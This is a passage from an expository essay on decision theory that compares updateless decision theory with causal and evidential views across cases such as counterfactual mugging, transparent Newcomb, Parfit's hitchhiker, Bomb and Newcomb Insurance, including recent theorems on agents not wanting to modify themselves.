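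Yet either agent would have committed to paying if offered the chance before the toss. EDT would commit because doing so is evidence that Omega will predict payment, and CDT because doing so would cause that prediction, provided Omega had not already studied the agent. Each would pay up to $45 for a device that forced it to hand over $10 on heads.

Unlike the player with the switch, both agents want the same things after the toss as before, and only their probabilities have changed. Updating is normally harmless, but here what an agent would do on heads also determines what she gets on tails, and once she updates on heads, she gives tails no weight.

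UDT keeps the weights on heads and tails at one half each. *Towards a New Decision Theory* explains the choice by treating the world as a computer program that runs the agent's code. The code's output for the input "heads" determines whether the agent loses $10 if the coin lands heads and, through Omega's prediction of that output, whether she gains $100 if it lands tails. She chooses the output with the highest average payoff over both cases, so she pays. Demski and colleagues compare this to a utilitarian calculation over the agent's possible selves, in which the one who sees heads gives up $10 for the benefit of the one who sees tails.

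Nesov's original version has stakes of $100 and $10,000, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. He noted that an agent who heard about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay. But he stipulated that she first hears of it after the toss and will never meet Omega again. He then asked whether giving up the money counts as winning. According to LessWrong, he pointed out that one could read the slogan "Rationalists Should Win" as advice to refuse.

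One commenter on his post answered by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. Omega tells you that it would have given you the $10,000, but it predicted that you would have refused to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and the commenter concluded that being that sort of person requires paying when asked. This is a good account of what an agent should want before she knows how the coin landed. A critic of UDT can accept it and still point out that an agent who has seen heads will receive nothing for paying.

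The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical variant where neither result of the coin toss is a losing one. Omega asks for $10 however the coin lands, then pays $100 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays is certain to make $90. A causal agent refuses on either result, because paying on one has no effect on what Omega concludes about the other. He gets nothing however the coin lands, so bad luck can't explain the difference.

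UDT does not tell an agent to pay everyone who makes a speech like Omega's. Another commenter invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives money to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega gives $100, and the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $45 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $100 × *p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%. The better policy therefore depends on the agent's prior about whom she might meet as well as on the odds of the coin.

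### Evidence about the coin

UDT agents do use some of what they learn, and it would be a serious defect if they didn't. Demski and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega flips the coin several times so that the agent can estimate the bias.

Assume first that, on tails, Omega asks what this agent would have done after seeing these particular demonstration flips. Let *p* be the chance of heads that she infers from them. Paying then has a positive expected value if

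100(1 − p) > 10p

which is the same as 100 > 110*p*, or *p* < 10/11. She should pay below that threshold and refuse above it. She leaves the final toss out of her estimate, even though she has seen it land heads.

If *h* of *n* demonstration flips land heads, the estimate is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It takes an unbroken run of nine heads to reach the threshold:

| Demonstration flips | Estimated chance of heads | Value of a policy of paying |
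|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | $45.00 |
| 8 heads out of 8 | 9/10 | $1.00 |
| 9 heads out of 9 | 10/11 | $0.00 |
| 10 heads out of 10 | 11/12 | −$0.83 |

In another version, if the final toss lands tails, Omega calculates the total probability that the agent would have paid, across all the demonstration flips she might have seen, and gives her the $100 with that probability. She should then pay even after ten heads in a row. If the sequence she saw had probability *r*, a policy of paying after it raises her chance of getting the $100 by *r* when the final toss lands tails. Her prior probability of tails is one half, so the policy gains her an expected $50 × *r* and costs her at most $10 × *r*.

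So the agent uses the demonstration flips exactly when Omega does. Demski and colleagues explain why by splitting the expected utility of a choice φ according to what the agent might observe:

E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o)

Suppose φ is a choice about what to do after one observation, and it barely affects how likely each observation is or how things go after the others. Then the terms for the other observations are nearly the same whatever she chooses, so she can drop them and will act as though she had updated.

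In most ordinary problems, the best policy chosen in advance gives the same answers as updating on each observation. In an example from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an AI draws balls from an urn that holds five red and five white, and states the probability of red before each draw. A logarithmic rule scores its answers. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red among the balls still in the urn, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent who updated after every draw would state the same probabilities.

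### Two versions of UDT

The rule that Dai first proposed, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. If the agent observes *o* and has a set of actions A(*o*) available, it takes

π\*(o) = argmax over a in A(o) of E_p(u | π\*(o) = a)

where "argmax" means the option that gives the highest value, π\* is the policy the agent actually has, and *u* is its utility. The subscript *p* is the prior. The agent asks how well it would expect to do, before any observations, on the supposition that it responds to *o* with *a*. In counterfactual mugging the answers are $45 for paying on heads and $0 for refusing.

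McAllister explains where those expectations come from in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent needs what Dai called a mathematical intuition, a function that takes an input and a possible output and gives the probability of each possible history of the world if the agent responded to that input with that output. The agent multiplies the utility of each history by its probability and adds up the results. Neither Dai nor McAllister describes how the function should compute these probabilities, so the formula defines what to maximize but not how to estimate it.

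Dai later found that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to press again. It remembers the payoffs:

| | Second press green | Second press red |
|---|---|---|
| First press green | $10 | $0 |
| First press red | $0 | $5 |

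The best plan is to press green twice. But suppose the agent thinks its two presses are independent and assigns probability *q* to the other being green. Green is then worth $10 × *q* and red $5 × (1 − *q*), so it presses red if *q* is below 1/3. If it reasons this way both times, it gets $5. Its low estimate of *q* was correct, and changing only one press would have left it with nothing. The two presses are therefore at a Nash equilibrium, like two players who coordinate on the worse of two options.

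The problem arises only because the agent can tell the two occasions apart. If they looked identical, the agent would give the same response to both, and UDT 1.0 would choose green. But an agent stuck on red would prefer to replace both responses at once, so UDT 1.0 isn't always reflectively consistent.

Dai fixed this in UDT 1.1 by having the agent choose a complete policy:

π\* = argmax over π in Π of E_p(u | π\* = π)

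Here Π is the set of all policies. The agent compares the four possible plans, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and adopts green both times. As McAllister describes it, the calculation doesn't depend on what the agent observes, so the agent can work out the best policy once, remember it, and look up its response afterward. But a policy covers every observation the agent could ever make, so an agent with a realistic range of experience could not compare all the policies.

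### When an agent has no wish to modify itself

Supporters of UDT had long expected that an agent using it would not want to change its decision procedure. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues published what they believe are the first theorems to that effect, which they describe as mathematical sketches. Earlier work studied agents that act only on what they can prove, and was hindered by Löb's theorem, which limits what a proof system can prove about its own reliability. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

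In their setup, some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond in a certain way to certain other observations. For example, a robot might resolder its own circuits so that it will pay Omega on heads. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, such as pretending to solder. The effective policy, eff(π), is how the agent behaves outwardly once its modifications have taken effect, with each self-modifying action replaced by its counterpart.

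The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, called Policy Fairness. It requires that the value of a policy depend only on effective behavior:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E_p(u | π\* = π₁) = E_p(u | π\* = π₂)

An assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, because without it the environment could penalize agents just for not modifying themselves. It plays the same role as the restriction to fair problems.

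The proof is short. Take any policy π_m that includes self-modification. Its effective policy, eff(π_m), produces the same outward behavior without any. Since eff(π_m) is already free of modifications, it is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness

E_p(u | π\* = π_m) = E_p(u | π\* = eff(π_m))

For every policy that includes self-modification, there is therefore an equally good one without it, so an agent that uses UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. For example, a robot that rewires itself to pay Omega does no better than one that goes through the motions of rewiring, changes nothing, and then pays.

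CDT does not guarantee that an agent will follow the policy it judged best in advance. The agent may decide that paying on heads is the best policy and still refuse once the coin lands heads, so rewiring itself beforehand would change what it does. An agent that uses UDT 1.1 will carry out the best policy without rewiring.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result because a single calculation fixes the whole policy, leaving no later self whose judgment the agent has to trust. They want theorems that respect what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle. It requires an account of trust to allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what its later self will do. Any real agent is in that position, because it has to do new thinking as new situations arise. UDT 1.0 fits the principle better, since an agent using it picks each response separately and can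 be unsure what its other responses will be.

Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 adds an assumption that rules out cases like the two buttons. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each response in it, considered separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's own response. The agent stuck on red violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is the better policy but each green press looks worse than red. Under the assumption, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that the agent believes its decisions are good, which is what needed explaining.

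Their main theorem replaces that assumption with several narrower ones, which are easier to follow with an example. An agent makes one choice on Monday and another on Friday. One of its options on Monday is to rewrite itself so that it will respond in a fixed way on Friday.

| Assumption | What it requires in the example |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | The rewrite changes only the response on Friday, and cannot install a further rewrite |
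| Fine-Grained Fairness | Rewriting is worth the same as pretending to rewrite and then responding on Friday in the way the rewrite would have forced |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the agent supposes only that it will make whichever Friday choice belongs to the best pair of choices, it expects to do at least as well as the best pair would do |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the Friday choice that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair |
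| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0 on Friday, though it need not know what it will choose |

Fine-Grained Fairness implies that the value of the rewrite equals the value of one particular pair of choices, pretending on Monday and the forced response on Friday. That can't exceed the value of the best pair. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair if its Friday choice is the one belonging to that pair. Action Coordination lets the agent replace that Friday choice with whichever one looks best by itself. The agent already knows it will make that choice, because UDT 1.0 chooses that way. So it expects at least as much from its best ordinary action on Monday as from the rewrite.

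This comes closer to what self-trust ought to be. The agent doesn't know what it will do on Friday and reasons only from the kind of procedure it will use. But the assumptions are strong, and Demski and colleagues discuss their weaknesses at some length.

They call the limits on self-modification severe. The theorem covers a change to a single response, but an agent with access to its own code could change all of them at once. They think the restriction can be loosened a lot, but not removed for agents that learn. Such an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was a good idea, because at any finite time it will have seen only some of the consequences.

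The faith assumption may be the hardest to accept. An agent might easily know that it will pick the best available option on Friday, but to satisfy the assumption it must also know, or overestimate, how good that option will be. The paper compares this to a chess player who knows how strong her next move will be before she has found it, and acknowledges that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean Principle after all.

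The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations, which is hard to do without contradiction. A framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues handles this kind of self-reference, but no real computer could run it. All the theorems also assume that the agent has a sensible prior, which is doubtful for an agent that hasn't yet had time to think.

### Updatelessness and logical causation

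FDT agents also pay in counterfactual mugging, but FDT combines two departures from CDT, and only one of them is responsible. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the two. They draw causal diagrams that contain one variable for the agent's decision, *D*, and another for the rule that produces it, written here as *R*. The main theories then maximize different quantities:

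- EDT: E[U | D, observations]
- CDT: E[U | do(D), observations]
- FDT: E[U | do(R)]

FDT is updateless because it leaves out the observations. It also uses a "logical" diagram, in which the agent imagines its code producing a different result wherever it runs, so a copy elsewhere changes too. In an ordinary causal diagram, changing how the code runs on the agent's own machine has no effect on the copy.

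An agent can make either change without the other. MacDermott and colleagues combine the evidential, causal and functional ways of calculating with and without updating, which gives six theories. They work out what each one recommends in Newcomb's problem and in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with identical code. Applying the same formulas to counterfactual mugging gives the last column:

| | Newcomb's problem | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma | Counterfactual mugging |
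|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Cooperate | Refuse |
| CDT | Two boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| FDT with updating | One box | Cooperate | Refuse |
| EDT without updating | One box | Cooperate | Pay |
| CDT without updating | One box | Defect | Pay |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate | Pay |

An agent pays Omega if and only if his decision theory doesn't update, whether or not the theory uses logical causation. Logical causation does matter in the twin case, where a causal agent who doesn't update still defects, because in an ordinary causal diagram his policy has no effect on his twin's.

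MacDermott and colleagues add that an agent who wants to act as it would have committed itself to act must evaluate policies instead of single acts, and must also stop conditioning on what it has seen. Evaluating policies does not help on its own, because if the agent takes it as given that the coin landed heads, a policy of paying is still worth −$10.

The distinction affects how much a supporter of self-endorsement has to defend. MacDermott and colleagues say that logical causation has an epistemic problem. A scientist can learn about ordinary causes by running a randomized trial, but no one can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would discover what logically depends on the output of its code. EDT without updating avoids this problem, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It seems to disagree with FDT only in cases like the smoking lesion,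 which some philosophers consider badly defined.

The theorems about UDT don't depend on logical causation either. Demski and colleagues define expected utility by conditioning on the agent's policy and deliberately keep causal notions out of their formalism. One can accept their results, and the argument for paying Omega, while doubting that FDT's account of causation makes sense.

### Self-trust and opponents

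Demski and colleagues have proved theorems that compare an agent only with modified versions of itself. They hope that later versions will apply to trust between different agents, such as a person and an AI system. In the current theorems, other agents come in through the expectation E_p(u | π\* = π), which includes the agent's beliefs about how those agents will respond to each of its policies.

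An agent can therefore meet every condition of the theorem for UDT 1.1 and still lose. Suppose a driver in a game of Chicken is sure that the other driver will go straight whatever she does. Her best policy is to swerve, and she doesn't want to rewrite herself, because a version of her that drove straight would crash. The theorem applies equally to her and to the driver who made her swerve.

A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a case in which both sides lose. Two people each write an AI that will face Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and finally a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against the other's AI. Neither AI can see the other's code. If both people would defect when playing the last game themselves, they would want their AIs to defect too, even if this required an exception to an otherwise uniform procedure.

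The commenter suggested a rule that needs no exceptions: the AI gives whatever response its author would have listed for that situation if the author had had unlimited time to prepare. An AI that follows this rule pays Omega, and the commenter thought the rule was reflectively consistent. But two programs that use it in the Prisoner's Dilemma will both defect, and each will get 1 point instead of 3 under the payoffs given earlier.

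## The case for judging each choice when it is made

Many causal decision theorists admit that another procedure would earn them more in Newcomb's problem, but deny that this shows a flaw in their own. They think an agent should choose the best act available to her, given everything she knows at the time. She may wish she were a different kind of agent, but that doesn't mean she chose wrongly.

### Rachel and Irene

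The philosopher James Joyce made this point in 1999 with two characters who face a version of Newcomb's problem. Irene takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Rachel takes both and gets $1,000. When Irene asks, Rachel admits that she wishes she were more like Irene. But the predictor had already judged that Rachel would take both boxes, so by the time she chose, she could only get $1,000 or nothing, and she took the $1,000. Rachel envies Irene for being able to choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, but still thinks Irene chose badly by taking the smaller sum.

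Lewis took the same position in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. He wrote that whether or not the million is waiting, "we have no choice between taking it and leaving it". In a similar dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer complains that it isn't fair to compare her winnings with those of a one-boxer who had more money in front of her.

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that an agent can be rational even in choosing something she knows she will regret. He requires only that she maximize causal expected utility in light of all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. Rachel meets this standard, although she is reflectively inconsistent.

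Unlike the woman with the gene for throat abscesses, who wished only for different genes, Rachel wishes for a different way of choosing, since the predictor looked at that when it decided whether to fill the box. So Rachel must also claim that a way of choosing can be worth having even though it leads to bad choices.

### Parfit's armed robbery

In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), a robber breaks into Parfit's house and gives him five minutes to open a safe full of gold before he starts shooting Parfit's children one by one. Handing over the gold would be a mistake, because the robber would probably kill the whole family to stop them from giving the police the make and number of his car. Ignoring the threat would also be a mistake, because he would probably kill one child to show that he meant it.

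Parfit has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks some and is soon saying that he loves his children, so the robber should please kill them. When the robber tortures him, Parfit cries out that it is agony and asks him to go on. No threat can now induce Parfit to open the safe, so the robber can only run. He also has less reason to kill Parfit, since someone in this state is unlikely to write down the licence number of his car.

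It was rational for Parfit to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is irrational. He might hurt himself or his children before the police arrive, though the risk is small because he has no gun. While the robber is in the house, Parfit has every reason to stay in this state, even though his acts are crazy. He calls this "rational irrationality". He uses the case to reject the principle that if it is rational to give yourself a motive, and would be irrational to get rid of it, then it can't be irrational to act on it.

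The same thing can happen without a robber. Parfit describes Kate, a writer who judges what is good for her only by how happy it makes her, but whose strongest desire is to write good books. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, and believes that doing so is irrational. But if she cared less about the books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. She therefore thinks the bad days are worth enduring and doesn't consider herself irrational.

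Parfit also asks what follows if one theory of rationality implies that we should believe another. His example is the self-interest theory, which holds that it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. If nobody can lie convincingly, people will refuse to make agreements with anyone who would break a promise for personal gain, so it is in each person's interest to become trustworthy. If the only way to become trustworthy is to believe that it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so will be worse for you, the self-interest theory implies that you should acquire that belief.

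This recommendation doesn't show that the belief is true. If the self-interest theory is correct, the belief is false because it contradicts the theory, and if the theory is incorrect, its recommendation gives the belief no support. Parfit compares the belief to a dying man's belief that he is healthy, which he might pay a hypnotist to give him. That belief might be worth the fee even though it would be false.

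A causal decision theorist can say the same about the agent who would rewrite himself to take one box. Rewriting himself may be wise, but that doesn't make taking one box rational. Supporters of self-endorsement can accept this and still object to a theory that advises its followers to abandon it. Parfit answers that a theory doesn't fail in its own terms when people follow its advice, even if the advice is to become people who will sometimes act against the theory.

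The robbery case refutes the claim that acting on a useful motive is always rational, but it leaves open whether acting on a disposition to refuse threats, or to take one box, might be rational. Parfit's later acts are dangerous because the drug stops him from responding to reasons of any kind. A father who never gave in to threats would have the same protection without the danger, provided the robber could see that he never gave in.

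### The Binding Principle

Agents without a device like Parfit's drug can do very badly under standard decision theory, as Eve did when she accepted every piece of Satan's apple. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that this isn't a flaw in the theory. In their view, rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations because they lack a useful ability. Meacham turns their defense into what he calls the Binding Principle: if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against it.

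Judging each choice when it is made would excuse a lot of wasteful behavior. In one of Meacham's cases, a man stands in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will go to and is waiting there. The man needs an hour to reach either city and has five hours before jackals eat him. If he follows CDT, he sets off towards Aleppo, becomes more confident that Death is there, and turns around. Then he becomes more confident that Death is in Damascus and turns around again. He wanders for four hours, hot and thirsty, before going to whichever city is closer. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would pick a city and walk there.

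Meacham thinks the Binding Principle is wrong, because saying that the man would be fine if he could bind himself amounts to saying that he would be fine in a different decision problem. Meacham compares this with an older defense of CDT, which supposes that the man can choose his city with a random device that Death can't predict, giving him a 50% chance of survival. The device would help him, but so would knowing everything, and a theory's bad advice to ignorant people isn't excused by the good advice it would give to the omniscient.

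He accepts a weaker principle. If no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result is not a mark against any particular rule. But some rules do avoid these results. Meacham describes one that he calls committal decision theory. Write *ic* for the probabilities an agent started with and *iu* for her original utilities. The value of a comprehensive strategy *CS* is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

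where the sum runs over the possible worlds *w*, and *ic(w : CS)* is either an evidential or a causal probability, depending on the version. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present situation, whether or not she ever made a plan. As in UDT, what she has learned still affects her acts, but not how she ranks the strategies.

One may ask why it is reasonable for an agent to use her old probabilities when she has better ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility with current probabilities, the question assumes that standard decision theory is right. He acknowledges that his own rule has bad results too. Under it, an alcoholic should go to the bar even though he expects to give in and drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

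### Two deciders with the same values

Under the Binding Principle, a disastrous series of choices is an agent's misfortune. Another defense is that no single agent made the series. DiGiovanni takes this position in an essay that draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, on which a person now and the same person later are different decision-makers. They may share all their values, but they have different evidence, and neither has a privileged point of view that the other must adopt.

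The earlier self then matters to the later one only as another person might, as someone to coordinate with. If their choices leave both worse off than another pair of choices would have, neither has necessarily made a mistake, because neither controlled both choices. The earlier self can still plan around the later one by turning down a trade that looks attractive if she predicts that her later self will follow it with a bad one, as the sophisticated chooser did when she left the switch alone.

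DiGiovanni distinguishes an intention from a commitment, which leaves the later self with nothing to decide. An intention leaves the choice to the later self, and he thinks it doesn't oblige her to carry it out, just as a person who endorses a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

Some time always passes between forming an intention and acting on it, so one objection is that a person who owed nothing to her past intentions could hardly do anything. DiGiovanni answers that in most cases she learns nothing relevant in between, or that forming the intention does determine what she does. People also get themselves to do unwelcome things later by changing their incentives. Once someone has forced herself to go to the gym, for example, exercising will seem easier than going home. Someone who has promised to keep a secret will feel guilty if she tells it.

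### Transparent boxes

DiGiovanni's main test case is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Meacham credits to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and fills box B only for agents she expects to leave the $1,000 behind when they see the million. Anyone who finds box B empty takes the $1,000.

| What the agent does on seeing the million | Expected payoff before she looks | Payoff once she sees the million |
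|---|---|---|
| Leaves the $1,000 | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |

Supporters of updateless theories judge the choice by the middle column, so they think it is rational to leave the $1,000. CDT and EDT use the last column and recommend taking both boxes.

DiGiovanni agrees with CDT and EDT here. The later self wants the million as much as the earlier self did, but she already knows whether it is in the box. If she takes the $1,000, the earlier self may have reason to regret that she couldn't prevent this, but the later self has made the best choice available to her. Calling her choice a choice of policy doesn't settle the matter, because leaving the $1,000 is the policy that makes the most money only from the point of view of someone uncertain about what is in the boxes, and the two sides disagree about whether to take up that point of view. Meacham accused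 his critics of assuming their conclusion when they insisted on current probabilities. DiGiovanni makes the reverse accusation, and both accusations seem to be right.

Leaving the money looks worse with a stricter predictor, who fills box B only for people who would take that box alone *whatever* they saw. Taking only box B is still the better policy in advance, worth $990,000. But an agent who follows it and finds box B empty must leave the $1,000 and get nothing. Meacham lists this result among the counterintuitive consequences of the evidential version of his own rule.

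Judging each choice when it is made doesn't require taking both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay suggested that an agent could combine time-slice rationality with FDT's view of predictions. Such an agent would take one box when she couldn't see inside, because her choice and the prediction depend on the same reasoning. She would take both when she could see inside, and would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. This combination is much like the updating version of FDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe.

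The disagreement may also be partly about what an agent cares about. Before she looks, she cares about all the ways the day might go, in proportion to their probability. If she then sees an empty box and cares only about the life she is actually living, she is like someone whose goals changed overnight. Her earlier self would have prevented the change, but that gives her no reason to pursue goals she no longer has.

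Some people's concerns don't narrow in this way. Suppose the agent would give all the money to a hospital, and the predictor predicts her choice by simulating her in detail. She can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, leaving the $1,000 may cause the hospital to receive a million dollars, so she has a reason to leave it that a selfish agent lacks. The two agents can therefore choose differently when faced with the same boxes, without either reasoning badly.

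### The ride out of the desert

In a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a woman without cash is stranded in the desert and will die if nobody helps her. A selfish driver who is very good at reading people stops. He will take her to the city only if he expects her to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. Once they arrive, he has no way to make her pay.

In the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, because she is already safe. Drivers foresee this and leave people who would keep the money in the desert. If the driver is right 99% of the time, a woman who would pay has a 99% chance of rescue and a woman who wouldn't has a 1% chance. Being disposed to pay is therefore better for anyone who values her life at more than about $1,010. UDT and FDT recommend paying.

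Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, points out that in the desert he would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his arm if he failed to pay. He asks why he shouldn't skip the expensive device and just pay. His question is strong because the device only makes him do something he could do anyway.

DiGiovanni answers with a different story, in which your mother, who values your life as much as you do, finds you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Nobody would ask why she doesn't burn it. She is delighted that you are alive, but burning the money would do nothing to bring that about. On the time-slice view, your later self is in her position.

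The comparison overlooks that the driver based his decision on what you would do, not on what your mother would do. Suppose instead that he rescued you because he correctly foresaw that she would burn the money. Supporters of UDT would say that she should burn it, and DiGiovanni would presumably say that she still has no reason to. The story illustrates the time-slice view well, but it would persuade only someone who already thinks that the driver's forecast is irrelevant after the rescue.

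Parfit's argument about promises implies a third answer. It is rational to become someone who pays, and such a person will reach the city, but this doesn't show that paying is rational. He and the supporters of UDT would agree about what she should want to be like and about who will survive, but they disagree about whether to call the payment rational.

### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case called Bomb as an objection to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take Right. If the predictor had expected the agent to take Left, she would have left it empty. The predictor made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is the last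 person in the universe, so nobody will learn what she does or respond to it.

CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for Right. FDT recommends taking Left, as long as the agent would accept a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of death to save $100. An agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb will almost certainly never see one, and saves the $100. In money terms, Left is the better policy for anyone who puts the cost of burning to death below

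$100 ÷ 10⁻²⁴ = $10²⁶

which is a hundred trillion trillion dollars. People take much larger risks to save much less.

Defenders of FDT say the example is misleading because it starts with the one agent in a trillion trillion for whom the policy goes wrong. MacAskill's side replies that the agent in the example knows she is that one. MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the best outcome. Walking into the flames to save $100 is an extreme violation of this principle.

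But leaving $1,000 in a transparent box and paying the driver in the city also violate the principle. Anyone who finds those choices sensible but choosing to burn to death absurd needs to explain the difference. The size of the loss doesn't explain it, because its probability is correspondingly tiny. The critics' view also has an uncomfortable consequence. If a causal agent could bind herself before the predictor studied her, and she valued her life at less than $10²⁶, she would bind herself to take Left. On the time-slice view, her earlier self would be right to do this, and her later self would be right to break the commitment if she could.

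### Newcomb Insurance

In transparent Newcomb, the hitchhiker case and Bomb, the agent learns something between when she would like to make a plan and when she has to act. Arif Ahmed describes a case in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* where she learns nothing about the world in between. Schwarz calls this case a great puzzle for CDT in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

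The agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected him to take one box. Before he learns what the opaque box holds, he must bet on whether she predicted him correctly. If he bets that she did, he wins $25 or loses $75. If he bets that she didn't, he wins $75 or loses $25. His total winnings are:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
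|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, a causal agent will bet that the predictor was right if he is more than 75% sure she was. He is almost certain of it, so he ends up in the first or third row. But taking two boxes and betting that she was wrong would have earned him $50 more than the first row whatever she predicted, and taking one box and making the same bet would have earned him $50 more than the third row.

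Ahmed uses this against the main argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That argument relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that a particular alternative would have left you better off. Ahmed claims that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports it equally for sequences of acts, and CDT violates it for sequences. An evidential agent avoids this problem, because taking one box and betting that the predictor was right is worth about $125 to him, more than any other plan, and he has no reason to abandon it halfway through.

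Schwarz replies that the idea applies only to what the agent can control at the time. The agent can't control his choice of boxes and his bet at the same time. He should treat his later acts as he would treat another person's. If two people both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each knows that another pair of choices would have been better for them both, but neither could have brought that pair about alone.

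This is close to DiGiovanni's view, except that DiGiovanni says the earlier and later selves disagree because they have different evidence. In Newcomb Insurance, the agent's desires and his beliefs about the world can stay the same throughout, so the two choices differ only in what he can control. Schwarz himself finds it strange that CDT's advice should depend on whether the agent makes the two choices together or one after the other, but he concludes that it does, because an agent who makes both choices at once has more power.

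### When to bind a later self

People who judge each choice when it is made have no objection to commitment devices. DiGiovanni says that if your earlier self really can bind your later self and so prevent a loss to both, your earlier self ought to do it. Justifying this doesn't require an updateless theory, because binding is the best act available to your earlier self at the time.

A comment on Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes an agent who badly needs such a device. He picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it predicted he would end up with, $100 in the next box in that order, and a bill for $100 in the remaining one.

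Suppose he picks A and then thinks he will keep it with probability *x*. Under CDT, keeping it is worth $100*x* − $100 and exchanging it is worth $100*x* − $60, so he pays for the exchange whatever *x* is. The predictor foresaw this, so the new box is empty and he has lost $60. The same thing happens if he starts with B or C. If he had bound himself to keep his first box, he would have lost nothing. Schwarz replied that the case was worrying, at least if the predictor can foresee how an undecided agent will end up choosing.

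Binding oneself in advance isn't always an advantage, even for an agent who could do it for free. In Schwarz's variant of Newcomb Insurance, the agent may also toss a coin in the first stage to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that he will toss it but not how it will land.

If he must settle on a complete plan at the start, every plan without the coin gives him a reason to abandon it. For example, if he plans to take one box and bet that the predictor was right, he can conclude that she expected him to take one box. Taking two boxes and making the opposite bet would then pay $175 instead of $125. The only plan he can rationally choose is to toss the coin and bet that she was wrong. This plan is worth $75, because the opaque box is as likely to be empty as full.

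He can do better if he makes the choices one at a time. He knows that he will bet on the predictor being right unless he tosses the coin. Given that bet, once he is confident that he will take one box, doing so still looks best to him, because it yields $125 and taking two boxes would yield $25. Taking two boxes is also stable in this way, but it yields only $25. Schwarz favors a version of CDT that picks the best of the stable options, so this agent takes one box and gets $125. He could rationally choose the coin plan but couldn't rationally carry it out, and he is $50 better off because he can't bind himself to it. The predictor gives better options to agents who can't bind themselves to a plan, much as she rewards one-boxers in the original problem.

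DiGiovanni grants that it may be sensible to convince yourself that updateless reasoning is correct, if this would make your later self act as you now want. But he thinks this justifies updateless reasoning in fewer cases than people suppose. For example, some writers use updateless arguments to decide what to believe about their own existence, but nobody could have wanted to bind her later self before she knew whether she would exist. He also suspects that people overestimate how much their intentions can bind their later choices. Someone who gives up money to honor a resolution, when she could still have decided otherwise, may be giving it up for a commitment she never made.

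## The case for judging procedures by how well they do

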